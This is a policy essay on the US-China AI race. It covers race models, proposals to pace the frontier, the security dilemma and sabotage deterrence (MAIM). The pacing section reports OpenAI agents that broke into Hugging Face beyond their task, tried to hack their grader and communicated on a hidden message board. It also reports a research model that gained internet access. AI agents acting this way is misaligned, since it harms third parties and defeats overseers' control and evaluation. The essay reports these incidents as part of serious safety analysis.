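American open-weight models do little for China at present. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December by Raschka's measure, which put it about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. American open-weight models were more useful to China in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 came out only 71 days behind the best closed models and any Chinese lab could build on it.

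### When AI does the research

The strongest reason to expect a wider gap is that AI is beginning to speed up AI research. AP (2026) reported, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

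Suppose a leading lab's algorithms improve twice as fast for a year while its rival's improve at the old rate of sixfold a year. The leader would make two years of progress in one, a 36-fold gain. By the formula above, the extra factor of six would add almost seven months to the lead, more than Washington could add by halving China's compute twice. A second such year would bring the lead well into Anthropic's target range, provided none of the discoveries leaked.

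Compute still matters to this process. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because Anthropic would also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

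If two labs had equal labor, including work done by AI, the one with 11 times as much research compute would progress about 2.9 times as fast. A chip advantage would then produce a lead that keeps growing, whereas the earlier formula gives a fixed lead. Anthropic has this mechanism in mind when it argues that an advantage in compute compounds into an advantage in algorithms.

Public measurements so far show no clear growth in the gap between the best open and closed models over roughly the year in which Anthropic doubled its speed. Chinese labs may have sped up as well, since they can use AI, including American models, in their own research. They may also have copied enough of the American gains to keep pace. Or much of the extra progress may be in models Anthropic has not released, in which case it will show up in the public figures later.

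Kaplan wrote in his December statement that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, for example, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index because the company had improved the later stages. Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports.

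A training run of 10²⁶ operations is within China's reach. An Nvidia H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common training precision. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 such chips could finish the run in three months. By May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips to Chinese buyers. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a large Chinese company from training a model on the scale of Anthropic's, provided it knows how.

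Discovering a method takes more resources than using it. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to run experiments, generate training data and carry out the later stages of training. His statement is in tension with Anthropic's paper from seven months earlier, which said most gains had historically come from simply using more compute. Both can be true if chips now matter mainly for finding better algorithms. In that case, the chip controls still slow China by slowing its research, but a stolen or published discovery can undo months of that delay at once. A government that wanted a lasting lead would then have to guard the labs' secrets at least as carefully as it guards the chips.

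### A lead in models without factories, power and customers

A more capable model gives a country an advantage only where the country can put it to use. In cybersecurity that can happen almost immediately, because the product is software. But even there a lead offers limited protection, because a model behind the frontier can still do serious damage. Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3, which was six or seven months behind the frontier, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet installed. It failed against Chrome, so the protection a lead provides also depends on how quickly defenders use it to fix their own software.

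Business customers care about price as well as quality. Moonshot charged half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison, but the same as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol. Interconnects AI argues that open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Once an open model can do a task, however, the cost of that task falls steeply. The leader can therefore charge high prices for the newest abilities while the follower does most of the routine work. Publishing Kimi's weights also lets Moonshot get around its chip shortage, since companies in other countries can run the model on their own chips.

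Anthropic accepts much of this and adds that China has abundant, cheap energy. Beijing already prioritizes spreading AI through the economy and putting it into robots and other machines. The Chinese armed forces have bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, where the number of vehicles may matter more than a model lead of a few months.

Factories and power stations also take longer to build than the lead has so far lasted. A single ASML lithography machine takes 18 months to build. A country whose models are 12 months ahead could use them to design a better chip or drone, but unless it already had the factories and the electricity to run them, its rival's models could catch up before a new factory had produced any.

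## Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of a democratic lead say that a country far ahead of its rivals can slow down to make its AI safe without losing its lead. Critics answer that trying to get ahead makes everyone go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race that allows for both effects.

### Two teams and a safety level

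In the model, each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the higher score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits both teams.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team finds its rival's victory. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

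Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake:

1. If the leader wins with safety level *s*, the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety level to just below *s* − *D*, so its expected payoff is also just below *s* − *D*.
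3. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as *s* − *D* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* can be no more than *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is larger than *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The formula assumes that the follower doesn't bluff by taking risks it would regret if it won.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. If a strategy of dominance raises the lead to 0.3, but the follower comes to dread defeat and its enmity rises to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375 and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5%. Safety falls because the lead grew by half while enmity doubled. The strategy would have made the race safer only if enmity had stayed below 0.6. Supporters and critics therefore disagree about whether the lead or the enmity grows faster.

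The paper gives every team the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in the three steps above. The result therefore depends on how bad China's leaders think an American victory would be, not on how much Americans fear a Chinese one. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI would make an American victory look less bad to them, while his talk of military superiority and an "eternal 1991" would make it look worse.

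A supporter can accept all this and still want a very large lead. Enmity cannot exceed 1 in the model, so a leader with a lead of 1 can take every precaution whatever the level of enmity. But with a lead that large, the leader would finish first even if it took every precaution and the follower took none.

In a version of the model with more than two teams, extra teams usually add to the danger. The lead that matters is then the first team's lead over the second, and in 2026 American companies held both places. A long American lead over China gives Anthropic little room to slow down if OpenAI is a few weeks behind it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. The United States can use a national lead for safety only if its companies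 slow down together, by agreement or by law.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 67%. Teams that discover a wide gap become more careful, but teams that discover a narrow one cut precautions, and narrow gaps are more common.

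Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the same problem for states adopting a dangerous military technology. They also found that learning about a rival has two opposing effects, since states compete less if they discover they are far apart and more if they discover they are close. A state that overestimates its rival takes unnecessary risks. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning. Amodei expects AI to decide military power, so by his account this race is decisive.

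How large must a lead be before slowing down becomes cheap? The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give an answer in the abstract. In their model, a country that pauses while its rival races loses the equivalent of 0.15 of its lead. If the uncertainty about the technology is 0.1 on the same scale, the leader's chances of winning are:

| Leader's head start | Both countries pause | Only the leader pauses |
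|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 97% |

This is good support for the claim that a large lead gives a country time for safety. A country with a head start of 0.5 loses almost none of its chance of winning by pausing alone, while one with no head start loses most of it. But the result depends on how predictable the technology is. With five times as much uncertainty, a lead of 0.5 offers much less protection. The leader has a 73% chance of winning if both countries pause and a 67% chance if it pauses alone, so the loss from pausing alone is still fairly small.

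The follower may take risks before it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when a state would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In their analysis, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off unless it catches up with the leader. That restraint is less dependable when the follower is both capable and very hostile, which is how many advocates of a democratic lead describe China.

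Leaders may also accept more danger when their margin is thin. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that, contrary to a common intuition, a worse possible catastrophe does not always give a government a stronger reason to stop alone. A government that stops will still suffer the catastrophe if its rival causes it.

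### Early months and late months

In an essay against asking AI companies to stop unilaterally, the blogger Scott Alexander defended a fallback he calls "plan C", in which the most safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can, build very powerful AI, and then use their lead to make it safe before less careful companies catch up. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) gives an economic reason for wanting such a lead. Close monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some power over prices. He argues that if the leaders paused, companies willing to take more risks would catch up. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

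Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that plan C differs from a race only in tone. He compares it with an openly jingoistic call for America to build powerful AI first and writes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing." In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander replied that his first choice was a pause by everyone and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. His reply answers the charge that he prefers racing but doesn't show that plan C would gain time.

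Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the leading country would normally build dangerous AI in 36 months and its rival in 39. A national push makes the leader 50% faster, and the rival responds by going 25% faster. The leader now builds it in 24 months and the rival in about 31. The lead has grown from three months to about seven, but the leader has 12 fewer months to prepare before the dangerous system exists.

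The push makes sense only if safety work is much more productive once that system is available to study. In this example, the push gives up 12 months of safety work before the system is available and gains about four months afterward, so each later month would have to be almost three times as productive as an earlier one.

Amodei gives a reason to value extra months highly when they come late in AI development. He writes that the question about earlier proposals for a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could barely deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal. But late in development is also when thieves have the most to steal, the system is most likely to escape, and generals and investors most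 want to use it.

A country can avoid this exchange by widening its lead with export controls on chips. These slow the follower without speeding up the leader, so they add late months without taking away early ones. They could still make the follower more hostile, but a country that combines them with a slower pace at home has a much better claim to be buying time than one that develops AI as fast as it can.

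Amodei partly agrees with the critics. In November he wrote that a company can do more to raise safety standards across the industry if it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the acceleration outweighs the improvement in standards. He argues that Anthropic's example pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better standards, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

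### The call to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026, many people in the AI industry wanted the option of slowing down. More than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking for the tools to pace frontier AI, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes the letter as a call to prepare in case pacing became necessary, so people could sign it without believing that it already was.

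The debate over the letter soon expanded to include a serious incident at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity test, the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People discovered only then that models in training had been using a shared message board for months.

Amodei cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) as one of two reasons for changing his mind. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. He proposed three steps:

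1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

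Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, soon joined Altman and Musk in supporting the plan. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg had taken the opposite position a month earlier, arguing that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership.

The essay is a change from January 2026, when Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, points out that he had thought democracies could not slow down because autocracies would carry on regardless. He still expects autocracies to carry on if nobody stops them, but he now treats a lead as time that democracies can use for safety. In 2024 he wanted them to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting settlement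 with their rivals. They cannot use the same months for both purposes, because a coalition that spends its lead on safety will have less of an advantage when it bargains.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation to implement the plan. Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the two proposals that would directly limit speed. One would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The other would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

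Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It would not slow every kind of progress, since people and older models could continue their research during it.

### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei argues in his September essay that AI development in democracies can slow only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If it slows by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks China could then dominate democracies militarily.

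The rule turns a lead into a budget. The table below applies it to three months, the most recent estimate of the lead, and to 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's target range. It assumes that China keeps its present speed and that each 90-day wait delays American progress by the full 90 days:

| What the United States could do | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | for 3 months | for 18 months |
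| Run at half speed | for 6 months | for 3 years |
| Impose 90-day waits | once | six times |

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. By his rule, a three-month lead cannot provide that much time, and an 18-month lead barely can. With the lead that existed in late 2026, his plan would therefore reach its goal only if China also slowed down or the lead first grew several times longer.

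Even an 18-month lead would allow less time for safety work than the table suggests, because slowing down by the full 18 months would use up the lead. Anthropic also wants democracies to have a lead so that they can negotiate from strength. If the US government insisted on keeping 12 months of the lead, it could slow down by only six months.

Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, either. A government that believed it had eight months and used them all would end up five months behind if the true figure was three. A cautious government would plan on the lowest estimate, and a worried one might not slow down at all. Bauschard points out that countries can also lead in different areas, and the rule leaves unclear which gap determines how long a government can slow down.

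*Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains a formal version of much the same rule. Two firms choose how fast to advance, while a safety threshold rises at a steady but slower rate. The threshold represents what people know how to control. The further the leading firm gets above it, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. In the pattern the paper calls pacing, the firm behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up.

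If safety advances at half the top speed of capabilities, a leader three months ahead can pause for at most three months, enough for safety to catch up on a month and a half of capability growth. With an 18-month lead, it could catch up on nine months. The model favors supporters of a lead in one important respect, since the leader pauses out of self-interest rather than legal obligation. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Embedded evaluators could reduce that problem among American companies but would reveal nothing about Chinese labs.

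The rule may be too strict for two reasons. First, if American companies slow down, Chinese labs will have less to copy, so the lead will last longer than simple subtraction implies.

The second reason concerns computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, not being a few months ahead. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could run at a little over half speed and still match the Chinese lab. A delay uses up a lead measured in months, but a country capable of faster research could keep to a slower pace for as long as that advantage lasted.

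Because the measured gap has not clearly widened, Chinese labs must be making up any such difference in speed, probably by copying. American companies would therefore have to protect their models and methods before counting on this slack. Parrack argues that a slower pace would help by giving labs time to improve their security.

He also suggests that pacing might not slow development overall, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release. A steadier pace could have avoided some of these setbacks. If so, safety and speed would not conflict, and no lead would be necessary.

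### What companies did with their lead in 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company."

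OpenAI made the first large pauses. On August 18 it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. At the end of September it also called off a planned release over safety concerns. OpenAI was responding to specific failures, and fear of another accident was apparently enough to make it pause. Nothing suggests that it first checked how far ahead it was.

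Anthropic's delay in November is the best example of a leading developer choosing to use its lead for safety. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him as saying that "a six-week delay is very substantial" and reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

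A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead but about a twelfth of an 18-month one. According to Parekh, Amodei compared the delay with a lead over China that is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and noted that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters for detecting misuse. It will not use a model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company can end them as it did its earlier commitments.

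Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if the world is six model generations away from a model nobody can stop, six such waits would delay it by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, but Amodei wants those to apply to every leading American company at once. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down whether or not its competitors do.

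Supporters can fairly say that the company with the best public model slowed down voluntarily, as their theory predicts. It did so at some cost and without a written commitment. But the American lead had not clearly grown during the year, so a larger margin cannot explain why companies became more cautious in the autumn. The Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and the resignations of safety staff are more likely explanations. No company has yet had an 18-month lead, and one that did could just as easily use it to sell more products or seek more power as to slow down.

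*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a way for one company to pause first without permanently giving up its position. The company would stop research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI did echo Anthropic's call for guardrails.

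A company that pauses uses up its own lead over its competitors, not the country's lead over China. If OpenAI and Google keep training while Anthropic waits until January, American AI will advance almost as fast as before. The delay may make Anthropic's next model safer, but it will give the rest of the world very little extra time to prepare.

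## How a declared bid for dominance could provoke a rival

A lead gives a country time to work on safety only if the country behind does not respond by racing harder or attacking. Political scientists have two explanations for why a government might do either, even if it only wants to be safe. One, the security dilemma, explains how states that both prefer peace can end up in an arms race. The other, the commitment problem, explains why a state that expects to be much weaker later might attack now.

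### The security dilemma

States have no police to call, so each has to protect itself. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out that many of the ways states go about protecting themselves make other states less safe, whatever the intention. Britain once needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, British leaders saw it as a weapon against Britain and often forgot that German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British navy.

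Good intentions do not solve the problem, because other governments cannot see them or count on them to last. Even leaders who want to leave things as they are cannot bind their successors. Jervis also thought that extreme differences in values make the dilemma worse, since a state then has more to lose if it falls under its rival's power. China and the United States each fear falling under the other's power in this way.

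Leaders often worsen the problem by assuming that a rival understands their motives. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the new NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors. He added that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet guilt. American officials would make the same mistake if they took Chinese alarm about American dominance in AI as proof that China had something to hide.

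Rivals also infer a state's intentions from how much strength it wants. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States insisted on 60%. The Japanese spokesman said his people would conclude that America wanted the extra margin so that it could attack. American naval officers agreed that the lower figure would endanger Japan's supremacy in its own waters. A stated goal of being 12 to 24 months ahead in AI invites a similar inference. If a country can defend itself with a lead of a few months, or with none, a planner in Beijing will want to know why it seeks a longer one.

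### When firmness provokes and when it deters

Whether a government should respond to a rival with firmness or restraint depends on what the rival wants. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains Jervis's "spiral model," in which two states want only security but compete anyway. Each arms out of fear and takes the other's arms as a sign of hostility. Restraint may end such a spiral, while firmness makes it worse.

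In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so firmness holds it back and concessions encourage it to demand more. Jervis gave Britain in the 1930s as an example of choosing the wrong model. British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because they thought better diplomacy could have prevented the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted security, but Hitler wanted conquest and the policy failed disastrously.

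Critics of a democratic lead mostly expect it to set off a spiral of mutual fear, while supporters expect it to deter rivals. China's response to an American announcement cannot easily settle the disagreement, because China would build up its AI whether it was frightened or ambitious. Its response to American restraint would be more informative, but *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* points out that the steps that would prove a state's peaceful motives often leave it more exposed to an aggressor.

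Governments can also fail to notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis found a British army memo from 1903 that compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building and left out the possibility that neither side would build. Scott Bessent's claim that China would never pause rules out mutual restraint.

Even if the deterrence model is right about China, it only partly supports declaring a bid for dominance. A threat deters because the rival will suffer if it attacks and be left alone if it doesn't. A vow to keep a commanding lead however the rival behaves gives the rival no reward for restraint. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI is conditional, but it requires much more of China than refraining from attack. A government can deter aggression by being strong and saying clearly what it will defend,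 without declaring that it intends to dominate.

### Two tests for how dangerous the dilemma is

Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma varies with technology and geography, and he proposed two tests. Can states tell offensive weapons from defensive ones? And does offense or defense have the advantage? The answers give four possible situations:

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
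|---|---|---|
| **Offense and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | States alarm one another, but all can be fairly safe |
| **Offense and defense look different** | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may pay | Doubly stable |

AI mostly fails the first test. A model that finds security flaws so that engineers can fix them can find the same flaws for an attacker. A satellite photograph of a data center does not show whether the chips inside are used to design medicines or to plan a war.

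Nuclear weapons further blur the distinction between offense and defense. Peace between nuclear powers rests on each being able to retaliate, so a leak-proof missile defense or a way of tracking the other side's submarines would count as offensive even if its owner wanted only protection. Some writers expect AI to provide both.

Jervis noted that a state with no wish to attack could give up research on hunting submarines. A democratic coalition could similarly promise not to use AI against China's missile submarines or early-warning satellites, while continuing to use it to protect its own networks. China would find this promise hard to check, and keeping it would make it harder for the coalition to learn how well its own submarines can hide, since navies learn this partly by studying submarine hunting. But by making the promise, the coalition would tell China that its aims were limited.

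The second test has two parts. One is whether a state must spend more or less than its rival to offset what the rival has built. If defense is cheaper, each reaction can be smaller than the one before, and an arms race dies down. The other is whether a state does better by striking first with the weapons it has. If it does, any crisis can turn into a war.

Nobody yet knows how AI affects this balance. In cybersecurity, it helps both the people who patch software and the people who break into it. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception, cyber resilience, fielding forces in large numbers, and letting commanders act on their own initiative. Deception and resilience help forces survive an attack, so the recommendation suggests that the attacker is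 not bound to win.

Beliefs about the balance can matter more than the facts. In 1914 trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage, and Jervis thought Europe could have been in the safest of the four situations if its leaders had understood this. But they believed that whoever moved first would win, so they hurried to mobilize. Jervis also argued that Soviet and other foreign views on whether nuclear superiority mattered came partly from what Americans said about it. He thought extra missiles would have brought a rival fewer political gains if American officials had consistently called them a waste of money.

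Advocates of a democratic lead are telling the world that offense has the advantage. Amodei's comparison of swordsmen and Marines and Chris Brose's warning about never catching up are meant to persuade Americans to stay ahead. But a Chinese official who believes them will conclude that China is in mortal danger whenever it is behind. Supporters can reply that if the comparison is accurate, China will work it out without American help. But if it is exaggerated, the advocates are creating a fear that makes everyone less safe.

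### The promise a rising power cannot make

Wars destroy wealth and lives that the two sides could have kept, so in principle there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argued that one reason states sometimes fail to reach it is that it may depend on a promise nobody can enforce. A rising state can offer its rival generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand better terms for itself. Both sides know this, so the declining state may choose to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Building on this, Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival for each step with concessions.

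A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming strong, while a preemptive attack aims to strike first when the rival is about to attack.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. Everything the two states are competing over is worth 1, with the present accounting for 0.1 and the future for 0.9. The weaker state has a 50% chance of winning a conflict now, but only 5% after the leader's AI has shifted the balance of power. Fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1, and it believes the shift will happen with probability *q*.

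1. If it acts now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.
2. If it waits, the most the leader can give it for the present is everything, which is worth 0.1.
3. If the shift never comes, it can still insist on 0.4 of the future, because it could get that much by fighting. This is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.
4. If the shift does come, fighting would be worth 0.05 − 0.1, which is less than nothing, so the leader can leave it with nothing.
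5. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.1 + 0.36(1 − *q*), or 0.46 − 0.36*q*.

The weaker state acts if *q* is more than one sixth. It does so even though conflict is wasteful and even though the leader has offered it everything available today. A higher cost of conflict makes it more patient:

| Cost of conflict | Value of acting now | The weaker state acts if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 17% |
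| 0.2 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | Never: it waits even if the shift is certain |

The example makes conflict more likely by assuming that the shift happens all at once, that the weaker state cannot catch up afterward, and that the leader takes everything it can. It also assumes that a single conflict settles the matter for good, whereas most sabotage would only delay an AI project. If the weaker state's chance of prevailing fell only from 50% to 44%, it would wait even if it were certain the shift was coming. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack might face only a small drop like this, because it could still do unbearable damage however good its rival's AI became.

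A speech changes the decision in this example only if it moves *q* across the threshold. With a threshold of 17%, a vow of dominance that raises *q* from 10% to 20% could cause a conflict. An increase from 2% to 5% would not, and if *q* was already 40%, the weaker state would have acted anyway. Many statements about winning the AI race are probably too vague to change a well-informed government's estimate much.

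Announcing what the lead is for can also do harm by changing what the weaker state expects to happen after the shift. Suppose the weaker state had expected the leader to leave it a quarter of the future. It would then act only if *q* was above 44%. If the leader announces that it will impose its own terms, and the weaker state now expects to get nothing, the threshold drops to 17% without any change in *q*.

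The same arithmetic supports the generous part of Amodei's plan. In this example, China would have no reason to attack if it were sure of keeping at least a third of what was at stake, even if it were certain the shift would happen. But it would have to trust that offer for years, through changes of government. The American order of June 2026, which cut off even allies' citizens from Anthropic's best models, suggests how quickly access can end.

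A promise is more believable if the stronger side could not easily break it. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be safer if the Soviets protected their missiles better. If an American government left China's nuclear deterrent secure, it would give China similar protection against whatever a later president might want.

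### A forecast of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang applied this logic to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argued that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals will sabotage the project before it can succeed, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought the leading AI powers were already in it.

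Two of the paper's three authors had helped promote the idea of a race, Schmidt as chair of the national commission on AI and Wang with his "AI War" advertisement, which appeared two months before the paper. Wanting America to be ahead is consistent with thinking that an open bid for total dominance would end in sabotage, but a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether Wang's advertisement was calling for a lead or for total dominance.

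*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the forecast into three claims: China expects American superintelligence to leave it powerless, China is willing to attack to prevent this, and the United States will back down when threatened. Each claim is open to doubt. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than those in the United States that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If so, *q* is low in Beijing, and China might not act even if the danger to it were real.

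IAPS also expects China to follow American projects closely, because American labs are unlikely to keep Chinese spies out. This somewhat weakens the case against declarations, since a government that can read a rival's technical reports depends less on speeches to judge how close that rival is to superintelligence. It would still need other evidence of what the rival meant to do with the technology.

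The comparison with nuclear deterrence is another weak point, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examine in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone will notice, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, against a project that may be years from success or already finished. It must also decide where ordinary AI development ends and a bid for dominance begins. Two governments could easily draw that line in different places and discover this only after an attack.

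Rivals may not be able to tell from spies and satellites how close a project is to succeeding. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be too large to hide. But *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that nuclear programs need enrichment plants and leave traces of radiation, whereas advanced AI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of sites already have. Both can be right, because an intelligence agency could find the data centers without knowing which one housed the project or how far the work had got.

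Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that capable states would be inclined to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anybody had a doctrine about it. On this view, governments can only choose whether to manage the danger, for instance by agreeing on measures that make a hasty attack less likely. That is a good reason to discuss red lines in advance, but a less convincing reason to rely on sabotage to keep the peace.

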